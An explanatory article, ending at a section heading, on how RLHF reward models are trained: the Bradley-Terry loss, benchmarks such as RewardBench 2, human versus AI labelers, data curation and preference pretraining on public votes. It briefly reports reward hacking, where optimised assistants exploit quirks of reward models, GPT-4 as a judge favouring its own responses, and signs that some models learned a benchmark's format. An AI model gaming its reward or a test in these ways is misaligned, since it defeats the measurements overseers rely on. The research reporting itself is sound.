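# Training reward models for RLHF: data sources, preference pretraining and inherited biases

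## How a reward model is made from a language model

A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained to give each response a single number, with higher numbers for the responses people would choose. Developers use it mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for turning a text-predicting language model into an assistant. One language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The assistant therefore learns from people only indirectly, and a systematic error in the scores can carry over into its behavior. The scores depend both on the language model whose weights the reward model started from and on the choices between responses used to retrain it, which are made by people or by AI systems standing in for them.

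### Why a learned reward

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, the network processes a very large body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An optimiser then adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The pretrained model can plausibly continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions. Developers usually add instruction tuning, which continues the same kind of training on requests paired with good written answers. Either the pretrained or the instruction-tuned model can serve as the base model of a reward model.

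Training a model to imitate good answers treats an invented fact and a harmless synonym as the same kind of departure from the example. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI encountered this problem when they trained models to summarise Reddit posts (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). Reinforcement learning avoids it by rewarding whole responses for their quality, but it needs a score for each response, and nobody has a formula for a good summary. The standard automatic measure, ROUGE, counts overlap with a reference text. It agreed with the human labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from the imitation-trained models, and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the models trained with human feedback.

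Reinforcement learning requires too many scores for people to supply them all. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used two million sampled texts in a reinforcement learning run, but their largest collections of human judgments held about 60,000. The reward model learns from the thousands of judgments and then scores the millions of texts. They asked labelers to choose between texts because the labelers could not give consistent fine-grained ratings on an absolute scale, and their tests on synthetic tasks suggested that choices carried almost as much information as ratings.

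### How the scores steer an assistant

The RLHF pipeline has three steps. Developers sample responses from a language model and have labelers pick the better ones; they train a reward model on those choices; then they train the assistant against the reward model. In the last step the assistant (the "policy", in the language of reinforcement learning) writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the finished text, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the assistant's weights towards responses that scored well. Stiennon and colleagues maximised this quantity for a prompt x and response y:

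R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y | x) is the probability that the assistant in training gives to the response, and π₀(y | x) is the probability under the model it started as. The subtracted term grows as the assistant shifts towards responses that the starting model would rarely have produced, and β sets the strength of this penalty. The penalty preserves some variety in the responses and keeps them close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable.

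A reward model's scores stop tracking human preferences when another model is optimised too hard against them. When Stiennon and colleagues increased the optimisation against one reward model, labelers at first liked the summaries better, then worse, and eventually the scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' choices. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found the same weakness at Anthropic. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised an assistant against the first model while using the second to check the scores. The two models agreed up to roughly 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model's scores rose above the second's, which suggests that the assistant had begun to exploit quirks of the first model.

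A reward model can also improve responses without further training of the assistant. In best-of-N selection, the assistant writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This requires generating N times as many responses. Researchers often use best-of-N to evaluate a reward model because it is more stable and takes less compute than a full run of reinforcement learning.

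### Building the model

Construction starts with a copy of the base model's weights. A language model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which it revises layer by layer; a final output layer converts the last of these states into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The developers discard that output layer and attach a new one that converts the hidden state into a single number. *CRISP* (2026), a project on reward models for cultural norms, uses the standard form:

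r(x, y) = w · h + b

The vector h is the hidden state at the last real token of the response, w is a list of weights of the same length as h, and b is a constant. The last token is the right one to use because, in models of this type, each hidden state depends only on the text up to its position, so only the last one can reflect the whole prompt and response.

The new layer is tiny and starts with random weights. Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights and hidden states of 1,280 numbers, so they replaced an output layer covering 50,257 tokens with about 1,280 new weights. Practically everything else in the reward model came from GPT-2. Training then usually changes all the weights, as it did in *CRISP*, but the inherited ones start at their values in the base model.

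The training examples are comparison pairs: a prompt, two responses, and a label for the preferred one. The network processes each response separately, together with the prompt, and produces two scores. A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns the scores into a probability that a person would choose response A over response B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

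This is the logistic function of the score difference. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labeler's choice. Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the formula gives A a probability of about 0.69. If the labeler chose A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If the labeler chose B, the probability of that choice is 0.31 and the loss is about 1.17. The optimiser changes the weights to lower the loss, which moves the scores further apart in the first case and closer together in the second, until B eventually scores higher. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect on the weights, since the loss is only 0.05 at a difference of 3.

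Implementations differ in how many texts labelers compare at once and how many passes training makes over the data. Ziegler and colleagues showed labelers four texts at a time and extended the formula to four options. They also trained for only one pass to avoid overfitting, as Bai and colleagues typically did. *CRISP* made two passes, and Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report in *REWARDBENCH 2* that more than one pass can help, contrary to the usual advice.

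### What the comparisons leave open

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would fit the example above exactly as well as 1.2 and 0.4. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this invariance to additive shifts. The shift can also differ between prompts. Adding 5 to the score of every answer about tax law and subtracting 3 from the score of every poem would not change the loss on any pair, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A higher score on one prompt than on another is therefore not evidence of a better response. Bai and colleagues call single scores "not directly meaningful", and they compared differences between scores when they tested their models for gender bias.

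This does little harm when the reward model is used to steer an assistant. Best-of-N ranks responses to a single prompt, so adding the same amount to all their scores changes nothing. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO, removes any such shared amount. It samples a group of responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Developers who want a stable scale set one after training the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, while Ziegler and colleagues set the average to zero and the variance to one.

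The difference between two responses' scores measures how reliably people pick one over the other, rather than how much better it is. If 69 of 100 labelers choose A over B, the loss on those labels is lowest when the scores differ by 0.8. If 99 choose A, the best difference is about 4.6. A small improvement that everybody notices therefore produces a larger gap than a great improvement that divides the labelers. A group split evenly between people who prefer brevity and people who prefer detail pushes the gap towards zero, although nobody in it is indifferent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats the Bradley-Terry formula as a local approximation to a more complicated feedback process.

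Preference labels that rank response A above B and C above D for the same prompt do not determine whether A should rank above C. Even millions of pairs cover only a small fraction of the texts an assistant might write, and a great many scoring functions fit those pairs equally well but disagree on other responses. Which function training arrives at depends on how the base model already represents text, and the base model can pass on values as well as skills. In controlled experiments, Malik and colleagues found that different instruction-tuned and otherwise post-trained base models, even from one family, yielded reward models with different strengths.

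### The possible stages of training

Developers train a reward model in two or three stages. They start with language-model pretraining, often followed by instruction tuning. Some then add preference pretraining, which trains the model on very large sets of comparison pairs from public sources, such as votes on forum answers. The last stage is preference fine-tuning, which uses comparisons collected for the purpose. The two preference stages can use the same loss and single-number output, but they differ in the source and number of pairs.

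Many reward models skip the middle stage. Ziegler and colleagues, Stiennon and colleagues and *CRISP* all trained a language model directly on the comparisons they collected. Bai and colleagues included the stage, and *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, enlarged it to about 15 million pairs. The stage is attractive because votes already exist in bulk, whereas the training set of Stiennon and colleagues alone took thousands of hours of labelers' time.

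### How researchers judge a reward model

The basic measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparison pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. Guessing gives 50%. The highest achievable accuracy is harder to state because people disagree about which response is better. In the summarisation project, researchers agreed with one another on 73% of the comparisons and with the labelers on 77%. On news summaries, which the reward models had never trained on, the larger model matched labelers' choices 66.5% of the time, while two labelers matched each other 66.9% of the time. So an accuracy in the sixties can be close to the best possible on one test and poor on another.

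Stiennon and colleagues also measured how data and model size affect accuracy. Across seven reward models and 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between scores, so careful studies also check calibration, meaning whether people choose a response 69% of the time when the formula gives it a 69% chance. Bai and colleagues found that models trained only on judgments of helpfulness were very well calibrated, and that models also trained on judgments of harm were slightly less so. They also found that accuracy dropped when both responses in a pair had high scores. This weakness matters because a well-trained assistant produces high-scoring responses.

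Benchmarks, which are fixed public test sets, differ mainly in who or what decides the right answer:

- Tests of objective correctness pair a right and a wrong answer to a question in mathematics, coding or general knowledge, and check the answers against a known solution.
- Adversarial tests pair a sound response with one that reads well but contains a planted error or drifts off the question.
- Tests of subjective preference use the choices of human users or of an AI judge.
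- Safety tests check whether refusals of harmful requests score above compliance, and often whether needless refusals of harmless requests score below it.

In one adversarial test item from Bai and colleagues, a user asks how the American presidential election works. One response admits to not knowing and suggests a web search, while the other is a fluent explanation that contains wrong numbers. Their reward models strongly favoured the fluent response. Anthropic's researchers had written the item by hand, and Bai and colleagues suspect that the models failed on it partly because they were trained only on responses from language models.

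Most recent papers report results on RewardBench 2, a benchmark by Malik and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI. It has nearly 1,900 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and "ties". A ties prompt, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, has several equally right answers, and a good model should not strongly favour one of them. Each item in the other five domains has one correct response and three faulty ones, so guessing earns 25%. At the benchmark's release in June 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a judge, had the top score of 77.2, and the highest-scoring trained reward model reached 76.7.

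Scores have since gone up. In June, *Skill-RM* (2026) listed Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model with eight billion weights, at 84.1, the highest score among the trained models it compared that output a single number. In October, Nandakishore (2026), in *CLM-as-a-Judge*, measured 87.6% for a Skywork model of the same series and size, but he left out the ties and used only 70% of the remaining items, so the two scores are not comparable. The best performers may no longer be trained reward models. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, claim the best results on RewardBench 2 and three other benchmarks for an ordinary language model that writes criteria for each pair of responses and then applies them.

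Some of the rise may not be real. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025) tested Skywork's models on 154 knowledge questions from the JudgeBench benchmark. Each question ends with an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times. Wang removed the instruction and the repeated letters, which does not change the correct answer. The flagship model, trained on 40 million pairs, fell from 80.5% to 66.9%, while four sibling models fell by about 5 points each. The drops suggest that the models had learned the test's format, though Wang calls his test imperfect, and Skywork has not released the training data that could settle the question. The model that *Skill-RM* lists at 84.1 is one of the siblings. RewardBench 2 was also newer than the other benchmarks when the Skywork series came out, so its items had had less time to leak into training sets.

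A high benchmark score does not guarantee a good assistant either. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores tracked results well in best-of-N selection but less closely in reinforcement learning, where performance could drop sharply when the reward model and the assistant came from different families of base model. Picking the top model on the leaderboard is therefore a poor way to choose a reward model for RLHF.

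### Reward models beside automatic checks

Developers now often train reasoning and coding skills without a learned reward, using only programs that compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code against tests. No such program exists for checking whether advice is tactful or an essay is worth reading, so developers still need a judgment of quality for open-ended requests. Alibaba's Qwen team used *WorldPM* in its RLHF pipeline in 2025, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) still describes reward models as central to such pipelines. Developers also use reward models to filter training data and to pick among sampled answers. However, Malik and colleagues acknowledge reports that simpler methods, which train the assistant directly on comparisons, work better in many cases.

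Another alternative is the generative judge, a language model that writes out its assessment and can give reasons for it, unlike a reward model that outputs only a number. It is slower, because a reward model needs only one pass through the network per response, and it can be less consistent. When Nandakishore swapped the order of the answers, Qwen3-8B, prompted as a judge, changed its verdict on 22% of items. The Skywork reward model, which scores each response separately, changed its verdict on 0.2%.

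Developers can also combine the methods. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines an overall score from a language model, scores against a written list of criteria, and checks by code. On RewardBench 2, the two model-based methods together scored 76.5, and adding the code checks raised the result to 78.1. Nearly all of the gain came from precise instruction following, which rose from 44.2 to 53.8, while the scores for safety and staying on topic did not change.

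## Comparison data from people and from AI judges

The prompt in a comparison pair for preference fine-tuning may be an old Reddit post or a request that a worker invents on the spot. The responses may come from one model or from seventeen. A crowdworker, a programmer, an anonymous website visitor or another language model may pick the better response. The choice of prompts, responses and judges determines what a high score from the finished reward model means.

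### Paid labelers

In OpenAI's 2019 project, Ziegler and colleagues took their prompts from books, news articles and Reddit posts. The language model wrote four continuations or summaries of each, and labelers from the contractor Scale AI picked the best. Offering four options instead of two let labelers compare more alternatives for each long article they read. The labelers learned the task from short instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had made. Scale then slipped questions with agreed answers into its freelancers' work and dropped freelancers who answered them badly.

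The researchers first tried ratings from 1 to 10, but these were inconsistent and drifted as the model improved. When many ratings fell on 7 or 8, a worker could also pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Asking people to choose one of four options instead avoided these problems, but people still disagreed. Two researchers picked the same option about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, while a researcher and a labeler agreed only about 40% of the time.

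The summaries from this project suggest that a reward model can learn its labelers' working habits. After training on 60,000 choices, the summariser copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labelers preferred its output to the human-written reference summary for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. They liked its output slightly less than that of a baseline that copied the first three sentences.

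Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for why labelers preferred copied sentences. The first is that the instructions told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, which is the easiest way to be accurate. On 30 Reddit posts, the researchers judged 26 of the copying model's summaries accurate, against 8 from a model trained by imitation. But this explanation does not account for labelers preferring copied sentences to summaries that people had written. The second explanation is that labelers can quickly check whether a sentence appears in the source, so those who mainly check for copying work faster. The researchers inferred this from the results and did not test it.

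Such habits were hard to catch because labels arrived while reinforcement learning was running. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, some of that worker's labels had already gone into the reward model. For their 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues therefore collected labels in large batches between rounds of training and managed the labelers much more closely. New labelers went through paid training that showed them the researchers' choices and reasons, and they stayed only if they were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before reading a post, labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post would overlook. They then used a nine-point scale to record which summary they preferred and how confident they were, but the training loss used only the preference.

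The project produced 64,832 comparisons. Across the training data, labelers agreed with researchers about 73% of the time and with one another 72% of the time. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest. Taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Stiennon and colleagues still collected only one label for most pairs because they wanted as many labels as possible.

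In a 2022 Anthropic project by Bai and colleagues, crowdworkers wrote their own prompts in open-ended conversations with 52-billion-parameter language models. At each turn, a worker saw two replies and chose one to continue with. For the helpfulness data, workers asked for assistance and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply. Over successive batches, workers made about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. They also recorded how strongly they preferred a reply. The researchers discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

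Bai and colleagues largely let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They selected workers whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, guessing that people who write well also judge well, and did not screen them by the labels they gave. In a later check of about 320 comparisons, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63%. Workers did little fact-checking and often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. Yet the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. This would be expected if some of the workers' errors were random and training averaged them out. But averaging cannot remove errors that most workers share, such as trusting a dead link.

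The criterion researchers ask people to judge by can affect a reward model more than noise in their answers. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness comparisons scored far below chance on the other kind, while models trained on a mixture did well on both.

### Trained annotators with written guidelines

NVIDIA's HelpSteer data sets still use human judgments, but with tighter quality control. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes detailed guidelines with examples, a training course, trial assignments that annotators must pass, and manual review. The data set has 40,476 samples, up from 9,125 in HelpSteer2-Preference (2024), and adds specialist subsets for science and engineering, code, and 13 languages other than English.

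The prompts for HelpSteer3-Preference come from two public collections of conversations between users and chatbots. Two models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt, and more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions judged the responses. Those working on science prompts needed a relevant degree, and those working on code needed experience as software engineers. All annotators could search the internet but could not use language models.

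Three to five annotators judged each sample independently. Each gave a score from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), skipping zero, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. The researchers kept the three scores closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result. Suppose five annotators give 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3. The three closest scores are 2, 2 and 1, which average about 1.7, so the sample gets a score of 2 in favour of the second response. The researchers dropped samples whose three closest scores differed by more than 2 points, and left samples that rounded to zero out of reward-model training.

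Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, compared with 0.88 for HelpSteer2-Preference. Kappa is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, and the weighting penalises large disagreements most. These values can't be fairly compared with the much lower 63% and 73% of the earlier projects, because the researchers computed kappa after removing outlying scores and disputed samples. In the example above, two of the five annotators preferred the first response, but the finished data set would not include their scores.

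Annotators' instructions and employers also affect the labels. Annotators were instructed to check code for sufficient comments and established coding style, so a reward model trained on their labels should learn to score both highly. Scores from Scale AI's annotators cluster near 2 and −2, while those from Translated, the vendor that handled the multilingual prompts, cluster near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale may train its annotators to give firm verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts were simpler and the responses to them closer in quality. The researchers also removed potentially unsafe prompts, so a reward model can learn little from the dataset about when to refuse.

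### Open crowds

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type their own prompts, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. They follow no annotation guidelines. Two released datasets contain about 55,000 and 100,000 votes. Because visitors judge answers to their own prompts, researchers cannot calculate an agreement rate from the votes as they can when several labelers judge the same pair.

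Reward models trained on such votes predict other votes well but do poorly on other tests. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets with the same recipe, and then one on all of them together. They tested the models on seven benchmarks, including a set of 16,000 Chatbot Arena votes and RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can detect small content errors when the style of the responses varies.

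| Training data | Who made the choices | Arena votes | RM-Bench | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 100,000 votes | website visitors | 69.4 | 58.4 | 61.7 |
| Chatbot Arena, 55,000 votes | website visitors | 67.1 | 55.6 | 62.5 |
| HelpSteer2 | trained annotators | 61.5 | 66.3 | 63.6 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | trained annotators | 65.5 | 70.4 | 68.2 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 64.4 | 71.8 | 68.8 |
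| Anthropic, harmlessness only | crowdworkers | 41.9 | 56.3 | 44.8 |
| All 39 sets together | mixed | 65.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 |

Of the 39 sets, the two Arena sets gave the best results on Arena votes but were among the weakest on RM-Bench. Anthropic's harmlessness data, used alone, came last overall, which is consistent with Bai and colleagues' finding that one kind of judgment does not substitute for another. But the sets differ greatly in size and subject, so the table cannot be used to determine which kind of labeler is best.

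### AI judges

UltraFeedback, from 2023, uses ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of ratings from people. It covers about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses written by a range of models. For any two responses to the same prompt, the higher-rated one counts as preferred, so four responses with four different ratings yield six comparison pairs. In the test above, this set did slightly better than either HelpSteer set.

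Cost is the strongest reason to use an AI judge. For the Skywork project, Liu and colleagues estimate that each human-annotated pair cost $0.10 to $0.70 and that each judgment took ten seconds to five minutes. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for roughly nine months, or around 100,000 in total. The team estimates that a language model's label costs a tenth to a hundredth as much as a human's. It also found language models more reliable than its annotators on mathematics and programming, where few annotators were experts.

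Consistency is a weaker argument for using AI judges. An AI judge can apply the same written standard to every pair without fatigue, but its verdict may depend on which response comes first, as Nandakishore's test of Qwen3-8B showed. The human scores in HelpSteer3-Preference average −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3, so they show almost no overall preference for either position. Liu and colleagues randomised the order of the responses, put each question to their judges several times and combined the verdicts of several models.

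The main objection is that an AI judge's biases enter the labels. Wang and colleagues point to earlier research in which GPT-4 favoured its own responses and those of models trained to respond as it does. A reward model trained on GPT-4's choices can inherit that preference, and a benchmark may fail to reveal it. GPT-4 also determined the correct answers to some of the harder chat questions in the original RewardBench, so reward models trained on its labels have an advantage there. Wang and colleagues add that GPT-4's accuracy on RewardBench, 86.0%, limits the quality of the data it labels. The best reward models trained on careful human annotation scored well above that.

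Liu and colleagues measured the gap between human and AI labels by relabelling pairs that their annotators had already verified. They counted how often each method reproduced the verified label:

| Labelling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
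| The same, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

The language models trailed unaided people by 6 points on questions with a definite answer and by 13 points on matters of taste. The larger gap on matters of taste supports the objection, since a judge's tastes can influence a label most when no fact decides it. But language models also contributed to the verified labels. The annotators could consult them, as well as search engines, and worked from guidelines for each pair that language models had drafted and people had corrected. The percentages therefore measure how closely each method's labels match the results of that procedure. They also favour the last method, whose examples came from the same verified collection.

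Some developers use an existing reward model as an even cheaper judge. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) reports that these labels matched the human majority in 71.4% of cases. The check covered only 30 items, so the true figure could be about 16 points higher or lower.

### Curation and the amount of data

Developers who can't afford new labels can select from existing ones. Skywork AI did this in 2024 with the Skywork Reward Preference set, which has about 77,000 pairs in version 0.2. It draws on HelpSteer2 and several sets that rely largely on synthetic text. The set had a large influence for its size. Liu and colleagues report that 16 of the 20 highest-scoring models on the original RewardBench in mid-2025 shared Skywork AI's base model or used very similar training data.

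Accounts differ on how carefully Skywork vetted the set. *RightDiff* (2026) describes it as having undergone rule-based filtering and human verification. Liu and colleagues, who work at Skywork, describe the training data of the first Skywork models as mainly unfiltered human preferences and automatically curated synthetic pairs. In their later experiments, filtering the set raised the resulting reward model's average benchmark score from 70.0 to 71.0, and adding the pairs rejected by the filter, with their labels reversed, raised it to 73.0.

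Recent projects still train on the set, but they treat disagreement with its labels in opposite ways. *CE-RM* (2026) had a small language model score both responses in every pair several times, and kept only the roughly 29,000 pairs on which the model picked the labelled winner at most 60% of the time. *RightDiff* had a much larger model write a judgment of each pair, and discarded the judgments that contradicted the label. A model may disagree with a label because the pair is hard, and therefore instructive, or because the label is wrong. The second explanation is more plausible for a large model than for a small one, but neither procedure can tell which is correct for a given pair.

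Skywork's second project, published in July 2025, started from 40 million pairs gathered from more than 40 public sources. Language models had written the prompts or responses in over 99% of them. Liu and colleagues curated this pool in two stages. In the first, annotators checked a small part by hand, and language models labelled a larger part, using up to eight similar human-checked pairs as examples. The team trained a reward model on the AI-labelled pairs, tested it on the human-checked ones, and searched the pool for new pairs resembling those on which it had performed poorly.

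The number of similar pairs the search fetched depended on p, the probability that the reward model gave to the human-checked choice. If p was 0.5 or less, the search fetched eight pairs. Otherwise it fetched 8(1 − p), rounded up, so a confident correct prediction with p at 0.9 brought in one new pair, and a less confident one with p at 0.6 brought in four. The team repeated the cycle eight times and accumulated roughly a million pairs.

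In the second stage, which involved no people, the team trained another reward model on only the human-checked pairs. It kept a public pair only if the original label agreed with this model and with either the best first-stage model or the language-model judges. This left about 26 million pairs.

An ablation, in which the researchers removed parts of the procedure to see what each contributed, tracked the average benchmark score over the first stage:

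| Training data | Starting set | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Uncurated | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI only | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with reversed labels | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Adding more data helped very little unless the data was curated. Another 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the reward model over the one trained on the starting set, and pooling all 39 public sets gave a slightly worse result than the best single set. Scores kept rising as the team added curated pairs. About 290,000 of these were enough for a model with eight billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

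These results seem to contradict those of Stiennon and colleagues, who generally lowered accuracy when they filtered their data. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still useful enough to keep, and removing the workers who agreed least with the researchers did not help. The difference probably lies in how often the rejected labels were wrong. A label that is right 65% of the time still pushes the scores in the right direction on balance, so discarding it wastes information. In the Skywork project, people who examined a sample of the pairs with reversed labels preferred the reversed version 92% of the time, so the original labels on such pairs were nearly always wrong and removing them helps the reward model. When people have made every label with some care, as at OpenAI in 2020, more data may help more than stricter filtering. Easy tasks need little data or filtering.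 In the 2019 project, 5,000 comparisons taught a model to write in a cheerful style about as well as 20,000 did.

Human annotators improved the Skywork reward models mainly because of the protocol they followed. The same annotators labelled three similar subsets of data under different conditions. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, the reward model's average score rose from 71.0 to 71.4. It rose to 72.1 when they also had AI-drafted notes on what a good response would need, and to 74.2 under the full protocol, which included search engines and language models for checking facts and code. The subsets themselves differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided human judgment may be due to chance.

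The case against fully automatic labels may also be out of date. In the first round of curation, filtering by language models alone improved the score by only 0.1 points, but the judges were models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. By the end, the team had added newer judges, some able to search the web. The whole panel, used as a single judge, averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, about the same as the finished eight-billion-parameter reward model. Liu and colleagues did not have the resources to repeat the automatic curation with the strongest reasoning models then available.

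All these scores come from public benchmarks, so Zhilin Wang's doubts about Skywork's results apply here too. But some of the improvement carries over to assistants. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a Llama model against the older Skywork reward model and, separately, against the newer one, both with about eight billion parameters. On four chat benchmarks, the resulting assistants averaged 31.6 with the older reward model and 40.9 with the newer one.

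Developers can give some pairs more weight than others, which allows finer distinctions than keeping or discarding each pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) treats agreement among annotators as a sign of how strong a preference is. On a data set with several annotations per pair, this raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points over the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, or matched that loss's score with about 30% fewer pairs. Annotators' response times were not a useful measure of preference strength. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) applies a more general example-weighting method to preference data, on the grounds that such data are noisy, come from many sources and often rely on AI judges.

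Curation also changes whose preferences the data represent. Skywork's annotators prioritized pairs with an objective answer and little controversy, and discarded pairs when they could not tell which response was better. Liu and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of the pairs in their pool are objective, and acknowledge that their fixed guidelines may miss minority preferences. Keeping conflicting preferences also has a drawback. In early experiments that the team did not pursue, reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to rely on superficial cues such as text format.

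## Preference pretraining on public votes and edits

Labelers produce comparison pairs slowly, but the public ranks text all the time. Forum readers vote on answers, and Wikipedia editors undo bad changes. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (December 2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained reward models on these records before fine-tuning them, a stage they called "preference model pre-training". They wanted better sample efficiency, meaning more accuracy from the same number of collected comparisons. Each of their public data sets held more than a million pairs, while a typical fine-tuning set held thousands or tens of thousands.

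### Why collected comparisons were scarce

In the same project, Askell and colleagues trained some models to imitate the better text in each pair and others to score it above the worse one. Training on comparisons helped most where quality is a matter of degree and usually has to be judged by people, as with summaries. On these tasks, the models trained on comparisons were much more accurate at picking the better text, and their lead tended to grow with model size. The two methods did about equally well on tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, such as writing a Python function that must pass tests.

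Good judgments seemed likely to become more expensive. Crowdworkers chatted with two models at a time and picked the better reply, about 6,000 times. The models' ratings rose steadily with size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters and then almost levelled off. The 13-billion-parameter model won 45% of its contests with a model four times as large. Askell and colleagues doubted that the two were equally capable and suspected that the workers, who had only simple instructions and an incentive to finish quickly, were missing differences between them. Workers need more training and time to tell strong models apart, which raises the price of each label.

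Public votes could reduce this cost if what a model learned from them helped it on a different task. Other researchers had found that fine-tuning on many different simple tasks improves a language model generally. The closest precedent was Delphi, a model for judging ethical questions, but its developers studied transfer from one kind of ethical data to another. The Anthropic team studied transfer between less similar tasks, such as whether training on votes on Stack Exchange answers would help a model judge summaries.

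### Making pairs from votes and edits

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites. Readers vote on the answers, and the person who asked the question can mark one answer as accepted. Askell and colleagues gave each answer a score:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

Answers with a negative vote count score −1. An accepted answer with 7 upvotes scores 4, because log₂ 8 is 3 and acceptance adds 1. An answer with 1 upvote that the asker did not accept scores 1, because log₂ 2 is 1. If both answer the same question, they can form a comparison pair in which the accepted one is preferred.

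| Upvotes | Accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | yes | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| 7 | no | 3 |
| 3 | yes | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| 2 | no | 2 |
| 1 | no | 1 |
| 0 | no | 0 |

The logarithm makes the score depend on ratios between vote counts, so acceptance raises an answer's score about as much as doubling its votes. Answers with 100 and 120 upvotes both score 7, so they cannot form a pair. Answers with 1 and 2 upvotes have different scores and can be paired, although a single reader's vote then decides which one counts as better. The training data record only which answer scored higher, not by how much. The researchers drew two answers with different scores for each question and skipped questions without such a pair. This gave 5.8 million training pairs.

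Reddit supplied 1.1 million more pairs. The two versions in each pair have the same post and chain of comments except for the final comment, and the version whose final comment has more upvotes counts as better. The team removed deleted comments and comments by bots, and kept only about 50 forums that it considered high quality, on subjects from history to skincare. It left out a forum where users judge one another's conduct, because that forum overlaps with one of the later test tasks. Earlier comments also have longer to collect votes, and Askell and colleagues describe no correction for this.

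Wikipedia has no votes on its text, but it stores every past version of every page, and editors often attach a note explaining a change. The researchers searched these notes for edits that reverted suspected vandalism. In each pair, the vandalised section was the worse text and the restored section the better one, with only the page and section titles as context. After removing links, citations and tables, they had 1.4 million pairs. These pairs involve a cruder judgment than those from the other two sources, because vandalism is typically false, misleading or irrelevant, while the losing answer on Stack Exchange may be sound and only slightly less popular.

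The three sources together contain 8.3 million pairs, about 70% of them from Stack Exchange. Some of the text had already appeared in the models' language-model pretraining, which included Stack Exchange and Wikipedia. The new information was which text in each pair people had preferred.

### Relabelling the pairs

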